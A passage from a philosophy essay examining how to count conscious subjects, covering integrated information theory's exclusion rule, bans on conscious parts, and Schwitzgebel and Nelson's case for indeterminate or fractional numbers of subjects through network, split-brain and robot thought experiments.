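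Much larger jumps are possible. Suppose a million people each have a value of 10 and the nation they form has a value of 9.9, so there are a million subjects. If slightly better communication raises the nation's value to 10.1, the nation becomes the only subject, and a million people lose consciousness without noticing anything. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find it implausible that tiny differences in structure could make arbitrarily large differences to the number of subjects.

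### Ties on the line

Nobody can calculate the integrated information (Φ) of two million processes. In 2016 Fekete and colleagues put the practical limit at about 12 elements with two states each. But we can use a simpler measure to see how an exclusion rule would work on Schwitzgebel's network: the smallest number of possible links we would have to cut to divide a set in two. This measure differs from Φ but shares the idea that a set is only as integrated as its weakest division allows.

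| Wiring | Highest value | Sets with that value |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate groups | 1,999,998 | 2, which don't overlap |
| Overlap | 2,099,998 | 3 |
| Within a Million | 2,000,000 | 500,000,500,000 |
| Everyone linked | 3,999,998 | 1 |

In Within a Million, the lowest-numbered person in any set has links with at most a million others in it. Each pair has two links, so removing at most 2,000,000 links always cuts that person off. Every run of at least 1,000,001 consecutive people reaches this maximum of 2,000,000. There are a million such runs of the shortest length, 999,999 of the next length, and so on up to the whole line, which makes about 500 billion sets with the same value. They all overlap, because each includes persons 1,000,000 and 1,000,001.

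Blackmon notes that the 2014 wording of the exclusion rule doesn't cover ties, a gap the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch calls "the problem of ties". If we choose the largest tied set, the line contains one subject, which includes persons 1 and 2,000,000 although they can't record each other. If we choose the smallest, the million mutual groups are still tied. If we disqualify every tied set, no set is left to choose, because each lower value also belongs to many runs of the same length. The line would then contain no subject, merely because its wiring is so regular.

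Ties would be rare in practice, because Φ depends on the elements' current state as well as their wiring. But then the subject might move as the state changed, a worry Fekete and colleagues raise about the brain. No one has shown that the set with the highest value at one moment must even overlap the set with the highest value at the next. On the line, experience might jump from one end to the other while the links stay the same.

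Adding two links to a network of about three trillion could also break the tie, and there could be two subjects or three depending on where we add them. If we let persons 1 and 1,000,002 record each other, the group from 1 to 1,000,002 has a value of 2,000,002, higher than that of any other set, and the remaining 999,998 people form a second subject. If we instead add a link in each direction between persons 500,000 and 1,500,001, the group with the highest value lies in the middle, and the people left over form two subjects of 499,999 each.

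The exclusion rule doesn't make subjects hard to produce either. Integrated information theory sets no minimum size for a subject, so we could produce a million of them by removing links instead of adding them. If we split the two million people into pairs and let each person record only their partner, no set larger than a pair is integrated. Each pair would presumably have a little integrated information and count as a subject, though its experience would be very slight. This takes two million links, far fewer than Within a Million requires. A fame theorist can avoid such tiny subjects by requiring a larger audience.

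### Depending on the surroundings

Blackmon's main objection to the exclusion rule is that it makes whether something is conscious depend on what surrounds it. Suppose T is a region of a brain with the highest value, and S is a part of T. The rule implies that S is not conscious. Suppose we then make an exact physical duplicate of S and connect it to a simple device that sends it the same signals S gets from the rest of T. If no overlapping set has a higher value, the duplicate is conscious and S is not, although both go through the same changes.

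This has the strange consequence that you could learn something about the rest of the universe by introspection. If you accept the theory and know that you are conscious, you can conclude that no larger system with a higher value includes the conscious part of your brain, however far away that system's other parts may be.

According to Blackmon, Mørch identifies three claims that can't all be true: consciousness depends only on what a thing is like in itself, conscious systems never overlap, and consciousness is made up of more fundamental properties. She would give up the third. Having the highest value would then bring about consciousness rather than constitute it, much as in Cutter's dualist laws. Blackmon replies that S and its duplicate would still differ in whether they are conscious, for no reason internal to either. He would rather give up the second claim and accept that conscious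 systems can overlap.

Blackmon also offers some evidence that conscious systems overlap. Before certain brain operations, doctors use the Wada test, anaesthetising one hemisphere at a time to locate language and memory. One patient later recalled that when the left hemisphere was asleep, every word seemed to be on the tip of the tongue. Blackmon argues that whatever noticed the loss was probably in the right hemisphere, and that it must already have been conscious to notice a change. By the same reasoning, part of the left hemisphere was also conscious before the test. The intact brain would then have contained at least two conscious regions, as well as the larger region that included them.

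A defender of exclusion can say that one conscious region shrank into the right hemisphere and later expanded. Blackmon objects that the right hemisphere would then remember experiences it had never had. This seems less troubling than he suggests, because the patient had those experiences and the working hemisphere may have stored a record of them. The Wada test shows that either hemisphere can support consciousness while the other is asleep, but it doesn't show that each has its own experiences when both are awake.

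### Bans on conscious parts

A simpler way to limit the number is to forbid conscious beings from having conscious parts. In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, and added that nothing capable of feeling pain can be divided into parts that each meet the conditions for feeling it. He wanted to keep a swarm of bees from counting as a single thing that feels pain. Blackmon notes that Putnam gave no further argument for the ban.

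A rule that nothing containing a subject can itself be a subject works poorly for the network, because it can increase the number of subjects. Suppose a million people who can all record one another are enough for a subject and any fewer are not. The rule then excludes the groups of 1,000,001 in Within a Million, because removing any one member leaves a million people who already form a subject. The subjects are instead all the sets of exactly a million people who can record one another. There are a trillion and one of these, about a million times as many subjects as without the rule. In the fully linked network, the rule replaces one subject with a number of subjects that has 602,057 digits.

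The opposite ban, under which a conscious whole prevents its parts from being conscious, leads to the mutual-group rule and a million subjects. Neither ban does much to reduce the number of subjects in the line, because they overlap instead of being nested.

François Kammerer proposed a more limited ban in 2015, in reply to Schwitzgebel's argument that the United States is probably conscious if materialism is true. His rule is roughly that a whole is not conscious if it seems conscious only because some of its parts have conscious thoughts about the whole. This would exclude many groups of people, but not a brain in which a tiny conscious creature does the work of some neurons, as long as the creature can do so without thinking about the brain.

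Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, objects that consciousness would then depend on people's motives. He imagines Leo, who manages video feeds from part of an ocean trench for a conscious group. At first Leo doesn't know about the group and just does his job. Later he learns about it, becomes depressed, and keeps working only because he feels obliged to the group. His thoughts about the group are now arguably necessary for his work, so on Kammerer's view the group should lose its visual experience of that part of the trench, even though the feeds haven't changed. Kammerer could adopt a stricter standard for what counts as necessary, but then his ban might never apply to anything.

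Schwitzgebel also suspects that the ban is ad hoc. Kammerer defends it by appealing to simplicity, since we shouldn't attribute consciousness to a group if its members' minds already explain what it does. But if we applied this reasoning everywhere, we might have to deny that people are conscious, because their cells could in principle explain what they do. If we apply it only to groups, we need a reason to treat them differently. Group explanations are also often simpler. An army may land somewhere because that place offers the clearest route to the capital, and explaining the landing through every soldier's motives would be far more complicated.

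The ban doesn't affect Within a Million as long as its "people" stand for simple processes, because such processes have no conscious thoughts about the network. If they were real people who had to think about their groups to play their part, the ban might exclude all the groups at once. It gives no basis for choosing one group from a million similar ones.

### Looking for natural wholes

Fekete and colleagues discuss two ways to find the boundaries of a conscious system. The simpler one is to measure every possible subset of a brain and look for "hot spots", where the measure is highest. An ordinary brain might have one hot spot that covers most of it, while a split brain might have two, one in each hemisphere. They consider this method ad hoc. It would also be hard to trust in unfamiliar cases, because we have no independent count of minds to check the result against. By Schwitzgebel's reasoning,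 it would face the same ties as the exclusion rule, with no principle for breaking them.

They would prefer a measure with what they call a systemic property. To test for one, we divide a system into two parts, let each part run without the other, and combine the results. If this differs from the result for the whole system, the parts depend on each other. The property is systemic if this happens however we divide the system, and if the system isn't a dependent part of something larger. A true whole would then differ in kind from its parts, and we wouldn't have to choose the highest number from a long list.

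They illustrate the idea with bees. If the other bees in a swarm only provide each bee with sights, sounds and smells, its brain works as it would if holograms replaced them, and there is no hive mind. But if their presence changes the rules by which each brain works, there might be one. The test is hard to carry out on a real brain. Switching off the brain stem would stop the rest of the brain from working, but perhaps only because the brain stem keeps the rest alive, not because it takes part in experience.

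Fekete and colleagues had no proven example of a systemic property in a real or model system, but the number of possible links in Schwitzgebel's network meets their definition. When we divide a set in two, the two parts together contain fewer links than the whole, unless no links run between them. By this measure, a set is therefore a natural whole if we can't divide it without cutting a link and it has no links to anyone outside. Each of the two sealed planets passes this test. The fully linked network, the Overlap network and the entire Within a Million line also pass, but no smaller part of these three does.

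The chain rule gives these same results. There are no ties to break, and small changes in wiring hardly ever change the number. But the cookie and the airplane again belong to one subject, even though only the people in the shared middle of Overlap can record both. A property that depended on more than the number of links might separate the two, but it would also have to avoid dividing the line into a million overlapping groups.

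## Giving up the whole number of subjects

Every rule for limiting the number of subjects has awkward results, so one option is to stop looking for such a rule. Schwitzgebel and Nelson keep theories like the fame view and give up the idea that a system always contains a definite whole number of subjects. On their view, ordinary people may each contain exactly one subject, but this is an accident of vertebrate biology. A strange enough system might contain 7/8 of a subject, or 1.34 subjects, or a number that is indefinite between one and seventeen.

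They assume that people are conscious because of something about the complex structure and composition of their bodies and brains. Some dualists and panpsychists can accept this, as can materialists. Their argument requires only one possible case without a definite whole number of subjects, whereas an opponent has to rule out such cases in every possible brain, animal and machine.

### Indefinite numbers and in-between numbers

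The number of subjects is indeterminate if nothing settles what it is, and intermediate if it has an exact value that isn't whole. Suppose that a workspace of size 1,000 contains no subject, a workspace of size 2,000 contains one, and the number rises in a straight line between them. A workspace of size 1,800 then contains exactly 0.8 of a subject. But if the number at that size is indeterminate, we can say only that the workspace neither definitely contains a subject nor definitely lacks one.

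Schwitzgebel and Nelson say that other philosophers find an indeterminate number of subjects easier to accept than a fractional one. They concede that it isn't obvious what could make a system 0.8 of a subject and not some other fraction. They claim only that at least one of the two kinds of case is possible.

### From no subject to one

Follow a fertilised egg until it becomes a newborn child, or a simple AI program while engineers improve it in tiny steps. Schwitzgebel and Nelson see four options:

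1. The system is a subject the whole time.
2. It is never a subject.
3. It becomes a subject suddenly, at one exact step.
4. At some stage, the number of subjects is indeterminate or intermediate.

A panpsychist who thinks that every collection of things is conscious can accept the first option, and someone who thinks that nothing is conscious can accept the second. Schwitzgebel and Nelson assume that neither option is right about every such series, which leaves a sudden jump or a gradual change.

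They find the jump implausible because the physical changes are so small. It would be odd if the lizards of one genus were definitely conscious while those of a very slightly less sophisticated genus were definitely not. Outside quantum physics, even sudden changes, such as water freezing or an overloaded beam snapping, have intermediate stages when we look closely. Schwitzgebel (2021) compares consciousness to baldness and greenness, which have no sharp boundaries, and asks whether someone waking from anaesthesia might for a moment be only "kind of" conscious.

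This is a good argument against anyone who expects consciousness to follow its physical basis closely. It has little bearing on the Within a Million case, where there is definitely at least one subject if anything is famous enough, and the question is how many more there are.

### Joining two brains

Roelofs describes a series that starts with two subjects, each with a separate brain. We connect the brains one neural link at a time until they support a single subject. Again, the number of subjects might stay the same throughout, change suddenly, or change gradually, or there might never be any subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reject the sudden change because one extra link would have to make the seemingly huge difference between two subjects and one. Roelofs, who counts every collection of concrete things as a subject, holds that the number stays the same, although there may be no exact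 moment when two intelligent beings become one.

In *Issues of Unity and Objectivity*, Lockwood (1994) considers the series in reverse. He tries to imagine staying awake while a surgeon cuts his corpus callosum one fibre at a time. To make sense of a gradual change from one consciousness to two, he supposes that the cuts would "snip" the relations between experiences one by one. The sight of a lamp might then still be unified with a mood, and the mood with a sound, when the sight and the sound were no longer unified with each other.

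But if unity can fail in this way, gradual joining doesn't have to produce an indefinite number. Suppose six processes start in two sealed groups, 1–3 and 4–6. Process 4 exchanges links with 3, then 2, then 1, and processes 5 and 6 then do the same in turn. The number of mutual groups starts at two and goes 3, 3, 2, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1. It rises and falls, but it is a definite whole number at every step. Just before the last step, the two groups are 1–5 and 2–6, which share four of their five members, so the last link turns two groups into one while changing very little.

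The argument against a sudden change in the number of subjects is strongest if subjects can't overlap, because a single link would then have to merge two entirely separate fields of experience. If subjects can overlap, as the fame view allows, the difference between one subject and two can be a single missing link, and Schwitzgebel and Nelson need another reason to reject a sudden change.

### One computer and 200 robots

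*Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2023) adapts its largest example from Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*. A computer orbits a planet, in constant contact with 200 humanoid robots on the surface. If the computer does all the thinking and the robots only send it pictures and sounds, there is presumably one mind. If the robots do all the thinking and the computer only passes messages between them, there are presumably 200. If the computer and the robots all think but exchange only limited messages that the receiver has to interpret, there are 201. If the signals are so fast and direct that it hardly matters where any piece of thinking happens, there is again one mind.

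Between these extremes, the parts share the work. Suppose 20 robots look at a field of flowers. Sixteen estimate that half the flowers are blue, and four estimate 70%. The computer might adopt the majority's figure of 50% or the weighted average of 54%. It then sends its answer back to the robots, which might accept it or compromise. Their plans could mix in the same way. If a robot's plan to pick one flower has a strength of 3.4 and the computer's plan to pick another has a strength of 2.6, the robot's plan wins only because it is stronger.

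The same four options apply as we strengthen the connections, and Schwitzgebel and Nelson distinguish two versions of the sudden change. In the first, the whole system abruptly starts to work differently, as water does when it freezes. They reply that we have no reason to expect this in every possible design, let alone at exactly the point where 201 minds should become one. In the second, the number of minds changes suddenly although the system works almost exactly as before. None of the robots would then report anything like splitting or merging, so it would be strange for consciousness to change so much when their psychology hardly had.

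They raise another problem for the second version. Suppose all 200 robots share a box of circuits that produces 999,999 experiences, and each robot also has one experience of its own, such as a faint shape at the edge of vision. A switch turns off only these private experiences. If flipping it turns 200 minds into one, someone could use it to make 199 minds vanish and reappear while barely changing the experiences. If the 200 minds remain, they have exactly the same experiences from the same circuits, and it is hard to see what makes them 200 minds rather than one.

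This problem also affects the definition of "subject" that Schwitzgebel and Nelson adopted two years later. If subjects are the largest unified bundles and the robots share the box's experiences, there are 200 subjects when the private experiences are switched on and one when they are switched off. To keep the prankster from changing the number of subjects this way, they have to loosen the definition.

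A fraction or an average wouldn't describe the intermediate robots well. Halfway between 1 and 201 is 101, but a reader would take that to mean 101 ordinary people. Each robot could also be connected to the computer to a different degree, so a list of 200 values would describe them better than any single number.

### Tiny Overlap and Massive Overlap

Schwitzgebel and Nelson use two further cases to show how overlapping bundles could produce an indefinite number of subjects. In Tiny Overlap, two alien brains share a little tissue. Each alien has a million experiences of its own, and they share only one, the faint sound of a distant motor, so it seems right to count two subjects. In Massive Overlap, a million experiences are shared, and only the experiences of the green dot and the red dot are not unified with each other. It seems right to count one slightly disunified subject.

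If the brains fuse slowly, the first case gradually turns into the second. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think that somewhere in the middle there are neither definitely two subjects nor definitely one. The overlap-weighted count would instead give an exact number between one and two. If each alien had about a million experiences and shared half of them with the other, the count would be 1.5.

Both cases are persuasive, but the verdict on Massive Overlap conflicts with the definition, which gives exactly two bundles in both cases and at every stage between them. The number of subjects becomes indefinite only if a bundle must differ enough from another to count as a separate subject.

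### Whether anyone can conceive of such a case

Many readers will think none of this is conceivable. *Ch.4 of Dainton's Stream of Consciousness* (Shores, 2013) describes two conditions Dainton asks us to imagine. In the first, we wake from brain surgery with a visual field whose left side is unified with the centre, and the centre with the right side, but not the left side with the right. In the second, sights and sounds are each unified with thoughts and bodily feelings but not with each other. We can't picture either condition, but Dainton grants that this doesn't show they are impossible, because whatever we imagine becomes unified in our own act of imagining it.

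Schwitzgebel and Nelson, who attribute versions of the objection to both Dainton and Bayne, make the same reply. They argue that it is a mistake to demand a single, unified image of experiences that are only partly unified, just as it would be a mistake to expect to imagine Marcel's taste of tea and another person's experience of a piano sonata as one experience. A creature with some of its neurons in its tentacles might remember or imagine its partly unified experiences, but its memory or imagination would also be spread among the tentacles and only partly unified.

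Bayne (2008) writes in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* that if a subject lacks a single all-encompassing experience, there is "no single thing that it is like to be such a subject". Schwitzgebel and Nelson could accept this description of their cases. They disagree with Bayne about whether such cases are possible, and our failure to imagine them is poor evidence either way.

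Schwitzgebel and Nelson's reply is weaker for the change from no subject to one. Here the opponent says that half an experience is hard to picture, and also that half of something is already something. However faint Marcel's memory of a glowing light becomes, it still seems to be an experience until it is gone. Schwitzgebel and Nelson answer that a borderline subject has no one definite experience for us to imagine. That is true if borderline subjects are possible, but the opponent denies that they are, so the reply still depends on the argument from gradual change.

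Dainton has another argument against partial unity, which doesn't rely on imagination. When a large grey circle appears in your visual field, every part of it is unified with every other part, and none stands at a distance from the rest. Dainton concludes that unified experiences fuse into a single whole, so nothing can be unified with one part without being unified with all the others. He tentatively infers that unity at a time is transitive.

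This describes ordinary experience well, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion. Someone who believes in partial unity can agree that two experiences are fully joined but deny that any experience joined to one must also be joined to the other. The fame view gives them a reason to deny it, because a process can be famous in two populations, alongside different processes in each.

### Whether unity is too basic to be vague

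A more technical objection starts from three claims that can't all be true: there is no vagueness at the fundamental level of reality, phenomenal unity is fundamental, and phenomenal unity can be vague. Many philosophers accept the first claim, and some, including Roelofs, accept the second. Anyone who accepts both has to reject the third. Schwitzgebel and Nelson point out that Dennett would have denied the second. They add that the objection applies only to indeterminate unity, since unity could be fundamental and still come in exact degrees, as mass does.

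We can deny that unity is fundamental without explaining it in terms of other features of experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that unity might be unanalyzable in subjective terms and still depend on, or even be, a functional or neural condition. So even Dainton's unanalyzable relation need not be fundamental in the sense the objection requires. The matter is simpler for a fame theorist, because on that theory unity consists in contents sharing an audience, and it can be vague how large or attentive an audience has to be.

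Segal (2025) argues that two of the leading solutions to Unger's puzzle about clouds fail for conscious subjects, even if they work for clouds. One is supervaluationism, the view that a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. Each precise way of using "cloud" picks out one of the millions of candidates, so "there is one cloud" comes out true. The other appeals to vagueness about what counts as an object. Segal is arguing against materialism, not responding directly to Schwitzgebel and Nelson. But they say little about what makes a number indeterminate, and if Segal is right, they can't simply use the account philosophers give of clouds.

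### Why not count the overlapping bundles?

Schwitzgebel and Nelson themselves raise the most serious difficulty for their view. Overlapping bundles of experience can be counted just as overlapping sets can, and nobody finds it mysterious when the number of sets changes abruptly. If we erase the 1 from {1, 2, 3} and the 4 from {2, 3, 4}, two sets become one. In the same way, there could be a definite whole number of bundles at every moment while experience itself changed gradually.

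They still decline to call each bundle a subject, because a system like Massive Overlap works almost exactly like a single subject. They think counting each bundle as a subject would be especially worrying if ordinary people are not fully unified. Bayne and Chalmers cite Dennett for the view that consciousness is often or usually disunified.

Suppose that 20 pairs of your present experiences are not unified, that no experience is in more than one of these pairs, and that everything else is unified. As with the network's cut pairs, this gives 2^20, or 1,048,576, bundles. Counting every bundle as a subject would put more than a million subjects in an ordinary person, which is worrying because it is profligacy and not just cheapness. Schwitzgebel and Nelson take no position on whether people are disunified in this way.

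This gives them a better reason to reject the large count than the feeling that a million is too many. We learn little about how a mind works from a count that doubles with every trivial lapse in unity. But this reason concerns whether the word "subject" is useful, and they chose their definition precisely to leave out how a system behaves and whether it operates as one person. They have shown that we may not want to call each bundle a subject, but they haven't shown that the number of bundles is indefinite.

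The reason also applies poorly to Within a Million. Neighbouring groups there function almost as one, but the whole line does not, because its two ends have no direct access to each other. The gradual series suggest that some wiring intermediate between two separate groups and one fully linked group has an indefinite number of subjects, but they don't show that the wiring in Within a Million does.

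Schwitzgebel and Nelson's own remedy is that a subject might need only sufficient, rather than complete, unity. They don't develop the idea, but we can apply it to the network by asking what share of the pairs in a group can record each other.

| Wiring | Share of all pairs that can record each other |
|---|---|
| Two separate groups | 50% |
| Overlap | 55% |
| Within a Million | 75% |
| Everyone linked | 100% |

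Within a Million lies exactly halfway between the two easy cases. If it is vague how much unity is sufficient, we should expect trouble here because of that vagueness, not because we dislike large numbers. On this measure, the fully linked network also remains a single subject after a million pairs are cut, since almost all of its pairs are still linked.

But the large numbers return when the standard is stricter. If 70% is enough, the whole line qualifies and counts as one subject. If a group needs 80%, the whole line fails. The longest unbroken runs that qualify then have about 1.81 million people, and there are about 191,000 of them. At 100%, the count is a million. So if all these standards are acceptable, the number of subjects is indeterminate between one and some very large numbers. It is then only indeterminate whether relinking the processes creates a million subjects, but a critic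 who thinks subjects should be hard to produce will not find that much of an improvement.

### What "no simple number" leaves open

Schwitzgebel and Nelson compare a partly unified system to a sky full of clouds. We may describe such a sky better by mapping how the clouds clump together than by counting them. For Within a Million we already have the map, because we know exactly who can record whom. A fame theorist could say that once we also know who is famous, there is nothing more to discover, and the number of subjects only summarizes what we know.

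That is a reasonable position if nothing depends on the summary. But in their 2023 paper, Schwitzgebel and Nelson ask how many people die if someone destroys the computer and its robots, and who is making a promise when one robot speaks it. "It is indeterminate" may be the correct answer to both questions, but someone who gives it still wouldn't know how bad the destruction would be or whom to hold to the promise.

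It can also be hard to tell which kind of disunity a system has. Hurley (1994), in *Unity and Objectivity*, discusses experiments in which Justine Sergent showed split-brain patients two numerals, one to each hemisphere. The patients did no better than chance at deciding whether the numerals were the same, but they could easily and accurately indicate which number was higher. Sergent suggested that the hemispheres share information about relative size but not about which numbers they have seen.

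Hurley imagines a patient of this kind who sees a 6 on the left and a 7 on the right. The two sides might share one awareness that the left number is lower, or each might have its own copy. The same question arises about the siren in Vogel's split-brain case. As Lockwood summarises her argument, nothing in the patient's consciousness could settle which is true, because a shared experience and two copies have the same content. Someone who says the number of subjects is indefinite still has to explain how this case differs from two subjects who are merely alike.

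In *Unified vs. Partly Disunified Reasoners* (2024), Schwitzgebel approaches partial unity through reasoning instead of counting. To infer "P and Q" from two separate beliefs, a reasoner must be unified enough to combine them. If one person believes P and another believes Q, neither will draw the conclusion. We could describe a partly unified system by listing which of its beliefs it can combine. In Overlap, for example, only processes in the shared middle could use the cookie and the airplane together. Such a list would be more informative than "neither one nor two", but it would describe what the system can work out. Only someone who already ties experience to that kind of influence would accept it as a description of what the system experiences.
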